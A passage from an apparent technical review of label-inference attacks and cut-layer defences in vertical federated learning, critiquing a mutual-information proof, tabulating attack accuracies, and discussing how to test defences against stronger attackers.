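$$I(T;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|T).$$

For one passive party, the proof treats the network as a chain from the features $X$ through the bottom layers $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and the top layers $S_1,\dots,S_m$ to the labels:

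$$X\to T_1\to\cdots\to T_n\to S_1\to\cdots\to S_m\to Y.$$

In such a chain, each quantity depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it. Mutual information with $Y$ can therefore only rise from layer to layer, and the paper concludes that bottom models extract features while the top model learns the labels.

The chain is correct if $Y$ is the model's prediction, because the network computes its prediction from the last layer. The true label is different. It exists before training and doesn't depend on the network, so it belongs at the other end:

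$$Y\to X\to T_1\to\cdots\to T_n\to S_1\to\cdots\to S_m.$$

The data-processing inequality, a standard result that the proof uses, then implies the opposite order. Processing can lose information about the true label but can't create any, so no layer can hold more of that information than its input does.

Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and the patient is ill when the value is odd. The feature determines this label, so it carries one bit of information about it. If the first layer outputs only whether the value is at least 2, its output carries no information about the label, because each half contains one odd and one even value. The information drops from one bit to zero, which the proof rules out. The error is in the proof's first step, which assumes that the features add nothing about the label once the layer's output is known.

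The top model can hold more label information than any single embedding only when it combines embeddings from several passive parties. Yet across all their datasets, Liu and colleagues report that the highest mutual information estimate for the top model is about 13 to 307 times the highest for the bottom model. Mutual information is hard to estimate for outputs with many dimensions, so these estimates probably reflect how easily a simple method can read the label from a layer rather than how much label information the layer contains.

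The paper also shows that mutual information between features and labels falls from task to task, as do the published attack accuracies. But merging classes lowers the maximum possible mutual information, from $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits for ten equally common classes to one bit for odd versus even digits. The scale used for attack accuracy also has a lower maximum when there are fewer classes, so the two trends would look similar even if the attacks worked equally well on every task.

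The estimates support only the more modest claim that labels become easier to read in later layers. This matters for an attacker with few auxiliary labels, who can use only what is easy to learn. An attacker with more labels or a better learning method could recover information the estimator missed.

### Moving the cut layer forward

The same paper proposes moving the cut layer closer to the features, so that the passive party trains fewer layers and the active party trains more. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this defence directly, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the proof. They started with the cut at the second-to-last layer of the whole network and moved it towards the features, keeping the total number of layers fixed. The table gives attack accuracy in per cent for two-party training.

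| Data | Completion, original cut | One layer forward | Three layers forward | Clustering, original cut | One layer forward | Three layers forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 40.6 | 29.2 | 37.9 | 28.6 | 18.7 |
| CINIC-10 | 52.8 | 41.2 | 26.5 | 44.3 | 24.4 | 13.8 |
| SVHN | 83.9 | 81.0 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 40.6 | 20.5 |
| GTSRB | 79.8 | 78.5 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 36.3 |

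Every attack weakened as the cut moved forward, and the joint model's accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, which is a good result for a change that adds no training steps. But the introduction's claim that three layers reduce attacks to random guessing holds at most for clustering on CINIC-10. Model completion recovered nearly two thirds of the SVHN labels and almost all of the MNIST labels.

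The one-layer result also depends on the attack. The paper reports a drop of nearly half on CINIC-10 and SVHN, which is roughly accurate for clustering, but model completion on SVHN fell by only three points. A defender who tested only clustering would greatly overestimate the protection.

In the relabelling experiment, the figures for the original task match those for a cut moved three layers forward. The attacks were therefore already weaker before the classes changed, and model completion on SVHN started at 64.5% instead of 83.9%.

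Liu and colleagues also combined earlier cuts with noise, clipping, compression, the autoencoder and a method that extends the label with random entries. The earlier cut lowered attack accuracy in all five combinations. It also helped in networks of 10 to 18 layers and at several widths. They present it as an addition to other defences, which seems right because it does not prevent all leaks. They found that an attacker who can see the gradients of the class scores can still infer the labels almost unhindered.

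An earlier cut also exposes the passive party. Its embeddings have passed through fewer layers, so they contain more of the original features, which the active party could try to reconstruct. Liu and colleagues warn about this and recommend a balance. For split language models, *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) cites research on why depth alone doesn't guarantee privacy, so it supports tests at different split depths.

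### Varying the attacker

The number of auxiliary labels can change a defence's apparent strength. Zou and colleagues fixed it at four per class. Kang and colleagues tried 40 to 400 in total and found that the attacker usually gained most from the joint training when it had 40 or 80. With more labels, the attacker's own model improved faster than the completed bottom model did.

Suppose an attacker with 40 labels infers labels with 30% accuracy alone and 60% with the jointly trained bottom model, while an attacker with 400 labels reaches 60% and 75%. The second attacker recovers more labels, but the bottom model adds only 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 30 for the first. Which case looks worse depends on whether a test reports accuracy or leakage (the gain from the bottom model), so a defender needs both figures at several label counts.

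The number of parties has a similar effect. Label inference tends to weaken as each passive party holds fewer features, so a defence tested with eight parties may get credit for protection that the split already provided. The undefended attack needs to be tested on the same split for comparison. Both benchmarks used two parties for their attacks, which avoids overstating the defences' protection in this way but doesn't show how well they work with more parties.

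Both benchmarks also rely mainly on published attacks and don't redesign them for each defence, so a defence that does well in them may protect only against attackers who haven't studied it. For example, if a defence cuts the network earlier to leave the attacker a shorter bottom model, the attacker could add layers to that model and train them on its unlabelled samples as well.

A test of adversarial training has to use a different attacker from the one in the training loop. If a defender trains the bottom model against a small classifier that works on fixed embeddings, testing it with a similar classifier mostly checks whether the training worked. A useful test would give the attacker a larger network and more auxiliary labels, and let it fine-tune the bottom model.
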